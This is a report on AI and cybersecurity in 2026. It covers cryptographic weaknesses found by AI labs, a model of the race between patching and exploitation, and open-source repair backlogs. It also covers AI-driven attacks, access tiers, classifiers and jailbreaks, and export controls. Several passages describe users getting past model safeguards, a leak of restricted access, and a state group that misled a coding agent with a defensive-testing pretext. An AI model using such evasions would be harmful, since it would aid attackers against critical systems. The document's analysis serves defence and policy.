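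For a fixed number of structured components, each of size *n*, the attack's running time is roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, so making the components larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The standards keep *n* at 256 and add more components instead. Ignoring smaller factors, the running time at *n* = 256 is 256^(8*c*), or 2^(64*c*), for some constant *c*. CIRG's estimate implies that *c* is above 15. If someone reduced it to 2, the running time would fall to 2¹²⁸, which is still enormous but in the range that designers aim for. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't yet know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

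Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on *unstructured* lattices, which lack repeating patterns. Its other results strengthened the case for using unstructured lattices.

Two other papers that autumn also mattered more in theory than in practice. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an attack on unstructured lattices that takes time 2 to a multiple of *n* / ln ln *n*. At *n* = 1,000, ln ln *n* is only about 1.9, and Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive an attack from the October work, but explicitly makes no claim that the attack is practical.

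### The weaknesses nobody has named

The third set of findings, which outsiders know the least about, concerns cryptography in everyday use. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the American agencies for signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

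The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update to the existing methods can remove them. The two companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They have not named the affected systems or published their methods. The remedy they recommend mainly replaces public-key methods, which suggests that the problem is there, not in the ciphers that encrypt stored files.

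Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. That is a sensible planning rule, but it doesn't establish that both are broken. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

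*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum methods and to remove several unapproved encryption methods. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards after assessing Anthropic's published results. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

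Switching protects future messages but not those that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. An AI company that sent secrets over a vulnerable connection in 2025 can't make them safe by changing its software in 2027. The security of signatures depends instead on whether an attacker can forge one today. An enclave that holds model weights and runs only signed programs offers little protection if an intruder can sign programs too.

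The NSA's advice surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier, who notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the post-quantum methods are relatively new and have had less time to survive attacks. CIRG's recommendations largely address this concern. CIRG encourages *hybrids*, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and designs that let operators replace a broken method quickly. The NSA's advice also included this ability to change methods, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

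It is harder to decide whether to keep the details secret, because publishing a method would help attackers before most systems have changed. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that officials have left people to panic without solid information, and that they should brief cryptographers and let them speak. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop some cryptographic research, and calls such restrictions unwise and unworkable. He is probably right that they would not work for long. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third in another country could do the same. Secrecy is useful mainly if people use the time to replace what is vulnerable.

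### Protections that would survive a better mathematician

Some protections don't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so no discovery about factoring, lattices or 3-SAT would weaken them. The clearest example is the *one-time pad*, in which the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length. Suppose the sender moves each letter of a message forward in the alphabet by an amount set by the key, and the result is DNU. The key FJC decrypts it to YES, while the key QNW decrypts it to NAY. Exactly one key gives each possible three-letter message, and all keys are equally likely, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949.

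A one-time pad needs a truly random key as long as all the messages it protects, and both sides must keep the key secret and never reuse it. In the 1940s, Soviet agencies issued some pages of key twice, which let American codebreakers read part of their traffic. The need for such keys makes the pad impractical for ordinary internet use, where a computer contacts thousands of strangers.

Physical separation is another protection that doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. A program can't send data over a cable that isn't there, though it may still find a covert channel or persuade someone to carry data out. The data cap in the SL5 draft doesn't depend on hard problems either.

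Ordinary ciphers (such as AES) and signatures built from *hash functions*, which scramble data into a short fingerprint, offer less certainty because neither has a proof of security. A better mathematician might break them. But they have much less of the algebraic structure that attacks on public-key systems exploit, so they seem safer than elliptic curves for secrets that must last for decades.

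A developer could use the one-time pad to protect model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. To move a 5-terabyte model between two sites, staff could fill one drive with random numbers, use them to encrypt the weights onto a second drive, and send the two by separate couriers. A thief who stole only one drive would learn nothing about the weights, however good the thief's AI was, but a thief who stole both could read them in full.

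## Whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers use them

Most of the world's software has no proof of correctness and probably never will. Its security depends on defenders finding and repairing each flaw before an attacker uses it. During 2026, AI made flaws much easier for both sides to find, but the speed of repairs still depends largely on the people who write, test and install them. Attackers therefore have the advantage for now. Defenders could regain it by greatly shortening the time between finding a flaw and installing the fix on the machines that need it.

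### Why more searching could end up favouring defence

The optimistic argument is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so a company with an excellent tool for finding them can use it before release, fix everything it finds, and leave an equally capable attacker with nothing to exploit. The company can also read its own source code, test for as long as it likes without being locked out, and protect every user with one fix.

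*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, examines whether attackers or defenders gain as both sides invest more. It uses *contest success functions*, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from what the two sides invest. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, increases in both sides' investment favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

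Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender misses it, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That gives 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9, and about 1 when it is 0.99. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. An article in War on the Rocks describes the end point, where the defender has found every flaw that anyone could find.

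Nobody knows where real software sits on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. One clue is that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. If the earlier model was finding less than a tenth of the flaws its successor could find, defenders using it were near the bottom of the curve, where better tools help attackers more.

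The example also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but somebody still has to write the fix, and every user has to install it.

### A model of the race for one flaw

A simple model shows how much that delay matters. The rates in it are illustrative, not measurements. Attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* times a year, and defenders at a rate of *d*. Once defenders have found it, the fix takes time *L* to reach the machines. The flaw does no harm only if both of these things happen:

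1. Defenders find it first, which has probability *d*/(*a* + *d*).
2. Attackers then fail to find it while the fix is on its way, which has probability e^(−*aL*).

The chance that attackers get a usable flaw is therefore

1 − (*d*/(*a* + *d*)) × e^(−*aL*).

A rate of 1 means that a search takes a year on average, and a rate of 10 means about five weeks.

| Attackers' rate (*a*) | Defenders' rate (*d*) | Delay (*L*) | Chance of a usable flaw |
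|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 days | 54% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 days | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 days | 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 3 days | 16% |

When AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, attackers gain, because the fix still takes 30 days. Making defenders another ten times faster recovers only part of the loss. Even if defenders found the flaw instantly, attackers would have 30 days to find it too, and at a rate of 10 a year they would succeed 56 per cent of the time. Only a faster fix could reduce that chance further. Cutting the delay to 3 days brings it down to 16 per cent.

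This suggests that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, that extra investment favours defenders in the long run, holds only if enough of that investment goes into repair.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that attackers search at a constant rate, but a published fix shows them where the flaw is, so they speed up just as users begin to install it. It also assumes that everyone installs the fix on the same day. It treats the two searches as independent, although people using similar models will probably find the same easy flaws early. A real network has thousands of flaws, and an attacker may need one of them or a chain of several. Many break-ins use stolen passwords instead, and attackers who have a usable flaw may never use it.

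It also assumes that both sides start at the same moment, and a head start could greatly change the result. Suppose defenders search at a rate of 10 with a 30-day delay, while attackers can't find the flaw at all for the first six months. Defenders then have about a 98 per cent chance of finding and fixing it before the attackers begin. A head start of this size is realistic against attackers who rely on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by about six months. In August, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a letter about using this "limited window", according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

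### What the repair programmes achieved in 2026

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, was the most visible attempt to use a head start. About 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software, and within weeks they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic concluded in May that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them.

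Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code fairly quickly. Users of a separate Anthropic product for business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day.

Fixes have come much more slowly in *open-source* software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to its disclosure dashboard, as quoted on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026).

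Over 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At about 3 fixes a day, clearing that backlog would take nearly four years even if nobody reported another flaw. Roughly 28,000 more possible flaws had yet to be checked or reported.

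These figures may undercount fixes, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic can miss those patches. When maintainers do work on a serious flaw, they take two weeks on average to patch it. Many projects have too few people to keep up, and some of their maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

VulnCheck, a security company, gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), setting 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and calling the result "a staggering failure". The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 come from the dashboard, and it is unclear why the two differ so much. Fixes shouldn't be divided by all 37,966 findings, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out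 that the public record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them.

VulnCheck's other evidence, about the widely used download tool curl, is stronger. Curl received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. Its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated 6 as low in severity and had yet to assess 9. Outside firms had judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but a real bug can still be unimportant to a project's maintainers, who have to spend time on each report either way.

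VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. This is a good reason not to read the model's 54 or 78 per cent as a forecast of attacks. The finding doesn't show that the other flaws were harmless, because a flaw that defenders find and fix first should never appear in an attack, and some attacks go unnoticed.

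Sending maintainers fewer, better reports may help. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

### From a released fix to a repaired machine

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, even if users have not installed it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it. But device makers, some of which have probably gone out of business, still have to build the new version into their own software, and owners then have to install the update.

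Fixes can also fail to reach users. Developers usually fix the newest version of their code first and then have to copy the fix into the older versions that people run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on cases where nobody copied the fix. Searching for these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy. An attacker who finds one gets a flaw that the developers have already located and described.

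Hospitals and industrial plants have some of the longest delays in installing updates. A hospital may not be allowed to change the software on a scanner until the manufacturer has approved the update, and it can't easily take the scanner out of use. A plant that runs around the clock may install updates only when it shuts down for maintenance, perhaps once a year. In the model, with a one-year delay, *a* = 1 and *d* = 100, attackers get a usable flaw 64 per cent of the time. With *a* = 10, they almost always do.

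In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, even though Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions of Windows 59 days earlier. The trusts were vulnerable because many of their computers lacked the fix or ran versions that Microsoft no longer supported. The attackers relied on a tool leaked from the National Security Agency to exploit a flaw that someone else had found, but AI makes it easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws themselves.

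NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) warns of a surge of fixes for decades of *technical debt*, the shortcuts and postponed maintenance that build up in old systems. The Record quotes the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as expecting "a rush of software updates" across every layer of an organisation's technology. An IT department that already takes a month to install ten updates will not handle a hundred any faster, so the delay may grow when, according to the model, it needs to shrink.

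### The attacks of autumn 2026

In February, Bengio and colleagues relied mainly on AI companies' analyses for evidence that attackers used AI. By autumn, government agencies were reporting AI use in incidents they had handled. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent harnesses that security testers had designed for legitimate work, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

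ARTEX is the harness that appears most often in these reports. In an alert on 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. People with very little technical skill could run several operations at once. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to take personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

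ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub in October, after its misuse became public. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

A second warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. It describes largely automated campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI uses "super intelligence" for all AI under an executive order, so the term does not indicate how intelligent the systems are. Skinner also reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity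 agency, had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies. Neither agency gave a total, so although there is good evidence that attacks have increased, it is unclear by how much.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had predicted the economics behind this in February. Suppose a tailored attack on a small organisation takes a specialist ten hours at $100 an hour and works one time in a hundred. Each success then costs $100,000, more than most small organisations could pay in ransom. If an agent makes the attempt for $2 and succeeds one time in a thousand, each success costs $2,000. A clinic or small water company that was never worth a specialist's time becomes worth attacking, even with a much less skilled agent.

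### How long good practice can hold

The NCSC nonetheless found that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that established good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. AI agents had become good at quickly finding weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The FBI similarly describes attacks that link several minor configuration mistakes until the intruder has administrative control.

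If that is right, few of these attacks depended on finding an unknown flaw first. The victims could have closed the gaps at any time, and their delay, in the model's terms, was already months or years long. This fits the lesson about delay. It is also encouraging, because an organisation can remove a forgotten key today without waiting for a patch.

There are two reasons to discount the NCSC's finding slightly. The NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed, and quiet attacks using zero-days are less likely to be noticed. Current tools are also easy to detect, which the NCSC warns may change if their makers start to value stealth.

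A week later the NCSC sounded more worried in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which responded to the news that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardened test network. The network followed much of the NCSC's advice, though no staff were watching it. The agency now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

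The two statements are compatible because they concern different attackers. Criminals in November had open-weight models, and even Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete Zero Energy. Good practice still protected against the tools that most attackers had. Once an open-weight model matches GPT-6.2 Astra, perhaps in the first half of 2027, good practice may no longer protect against those attackers, at least on unmonitored networks. States and others with access to the best closed models could overcome it sooner.

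Patching within hours would help a great deal. With *a* = 10, *d* = 100 and a delay of six hours, attackers in the model get a usable flaw about 10 per cent of the time, almost always because they find it first. Once patching is that fast, better searching by defenders would help again, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument suggests.

Patching very fast is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. An organisation that installs every update within hours has little time to notice a faulty one, so it also needs a quick way to undo updates.

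Defenders could also automate their response to break-ins. The FBI advises organisations to have their systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have staff review the decision afterwards. This makes sense against an intruder who needs under three hours. Hospitals could follow the advice for office laptops, where a false alarm is only a nuisance, but not for a ward's medication system, where disconnection could hurt someone.

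Futurescot describes a more ambitious NCSC plan, in which "red" agents search a network for weaknesses and "blue" agents detect and contain intruders in real time. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build strong attacking agents too, confine them to audited test networks, and train purely defensive agents on what they learn. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, says such defences are not ready to rely on and expects AI to benefit attackers more in the short term. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* gives the same view for organisations in Northern Ireland.

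### What governments can do

Paying for repairs looks like the best value for money. If each of the roughly 4,460 reported but unfixed open-source flaws needs 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, fixing them all would cost about $18 million. If all 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's list were real and needed the same work, the total would be about $152 million, which is little for a government whose hospitals, tax systems and power stations run on this software. The harder problem is finding people who know each project's code well enough to change it safely. Grants that let existing maintainers work full time would probably do more than hiring people new to the code. A government could also pay people who find flaws only when their reports include a tested fix.

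Deadlines can shorten the delay. In 2021 CISA ordered American federal agencies to fix newly catalogued flaws that attackers were already using, normally within two weeks. For *a* = 10 and *d* = 100, cutting the delay from 30 days to 14 reduces the attackers' chance from 60 to 38 per cent. But CISA's deadlines apply only after attackers have started using a flaw, which is too late for the first victims. A deadline also doesn't help a hospital that has nobody to do the work, or whose supplier hasn't approved the update. Regulators would need to set deadlines for suppliers as well.

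People who report a software flaw usually keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This custom is based on the assumption that few others will find the flaw in the meantime. The chance that attackers find it within 90 days is 22 per cent when *a* = 1 and more than 90 per cent when *a* = 10. A shorter window would push software makers to patch faster, but it would expose users whenever a patch came late. Governments could reasonably hold large companies with paid security teams to a short window and allow volunteers longer.

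Some old systems will never get another fix and need to be replaced. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, calls for urgent investment, and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Replacing a water network's control systems can easily take longer. In the meantime, the operator can disconnect old equipment from the internet and put a well-maintained gateway in front of whatever has to stay connected. This is cheaper than replacement and also reduces the danger from undiscovered flaws.

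Sharing warnings is the least expensive measure. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. This gives other users of the product a chance to protect themselves. The FBI's December warning lists internet addresses that attackers had used, but the FBI cautions that providers may since have reassigned some of them to harmless customers. Such lists go out of date quickly, and a small utility may have nobody to read them.

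An agency could do more for such organisations by looking for their weaknesses itself. A government's agents can find forgotten keys and unprotected connections just as easily as attackers' agents, which find them in minutes. With the owners' permission, an agency could scan every hospital and water company in the country each week and phone those with an urgent problem.

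## Limiting who can use capable models and chips

A head start helps defenders only while attackers lack equally capable models. Developers can create one by choosing who may use a model and by limiting what it will do. The US government has also applied export controls to models and chips. All of these restrictions are imperfect, and according to the latest measurements, they keep a new model's hacking ability from the general public for about five to seven months. How much that delay helps depends on what defenders repair in the meantime.

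### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic offered the partners up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

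In a scheme like this, the developer chooses the members. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of its partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

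*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had used the model since the day it was announced, despite the restriction. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. This appears to be the breach that Anthropic later ended within 90 minutes of a tip.

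David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. Suppose 5,000 people can use a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month is 39 per cent, and with 20,000 people it is 86 per cent. A developer that wants to help more defenders therefore has to accept more leaks, though it can cancel leaked access.

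The partners made good use of their head start on their own code, but open-source maintainers could not keep up with the reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that some reports came too late, counting 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that someone had patched before the company reported them. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3 per cent, which makes it harder for volunteers to decide what to fix first. Rosen and Covino had warned that limited access gives defenders an advantage only if those who have it share information quickly enough for others to patch.

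### Checking who the user is

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would open its security tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that passed identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Under the scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, approved defenders get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm.

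Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In October it began transferring Glasswing members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
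| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that apply for the Red Team tier must run background checks on staff and provide evidence of their security work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. It normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. No tier permits extortion or mass destruction of data.

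These checks would have hindered the state-sponsored group that told Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 that it was doing defensive testing. The group would have needed a registered company with a plausible record, or the stolen credentials of a real one, though intelligence services are good at obtaining both. Anthropic makes stolen credentials less useful by requiring members to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys in the Defense tier on 15 December. But organisations vouch for many of their own security controls, and an approved employee can still resell access. In November the NCSC was already seeing attackers use illegally resold access to closed models.

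### Refusals and filters

Most customers do not have to verify their identity, and they get a model that refuses some requests. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous work and adds *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look harmful. The developer decides what to block, but a request to find flaws in a program is the same whether the user intends to fix them or exploit them, so any rule blocks some defenders or lets some attackers through.

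Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many such errors in Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day to Glasswing partners, uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin": they also block requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the filter usually obtains something harmless.

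People can get past these filters with *jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing a request that evade a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so it tries to make universal ones difficult to find and watches for people using them.

It is hard to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. Another model graded the answers and counted 40 per cent of the attacks as successful, but a researcher who read those answers found usable harmful content in none of them. The same researcher found such content in 45.8 per cent of attacks on GPT-4o. The exact rates are uncertain because one person did all the reading, but the gap between the two models is too large to be explained by that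 person's judgement. A government that hears about a jailbreak needs to know what the user obtained and whether a public model would have provided it. In June 2026 the US government acted before it had an agreed way to answer those questions.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce. The department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

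The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to find several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any developer.

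Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the report described. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the order did not keep that ability from any foreign attacker, because Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model.

During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more ordinary coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

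Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Although no law required government approval, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

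On the available evidence, the order was a poor use of export controls. For two weeks or more it took the strongest defensive model away from organisations that were repairing critical software, in response to an ability that weaker models already had. The new classifier and the promises were gains, but the government could probably have obtained them without a shutdown. Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor, and officials may have known something they did not publish.

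The next order might be less disruptive. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that can check nationality could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, which would make such an order easier for a government to issue. Foreign attackers could still use a stolen American identity or an American front company.

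### Controlling the chips

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced of these chips to China. The original rule set limits on a chip's computing speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with a version that exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the limits, until Commerce tightened the rule a year after introducing it. Smugglers have also moved chips to China through third countries.

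Renting was a larger gap, because a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a data centre in another country without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The owner of the data centre has to know who its customers really are, but a determined buyer could rent through shell companies or spread its work among several providers.

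Even so, the rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Suppose a company's new model is five months behind the frontier at release. If the next one follows six months later, the company is eight months behind on average over that period. If the next one takes a year, the average is eleven months. The extra three months would be useful to defenders, provided that no other developer releases a comparable model during the delay.

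Chip controls act slowly because they affect models that developers have yet to train. They don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and an attacker needs far less computing power than a developer. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network for $168 in model usage, so no plausible limit on chips would prevent attacks on that scale. Chip controls are more useful for limiting development. Inspectors can also count chips, which may help states check that others are keeping an agreement.

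Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, which requires only another model's answers to train on. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Distillation should work less well for hacking, because a model can't learn much from one that refuses to answer.

### Holding back weights

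When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up all the restrictions on access described above. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible". Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish weights. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

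Some Chinese developers have nonetheless restricted or delayed their releases. In August Z.ai initially gave its new model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It delayed publishing the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, so the delay lasted about two months at most. Epoch AI's researchers then used the model to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

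Moonshot tried to weaken the model itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The filtering removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

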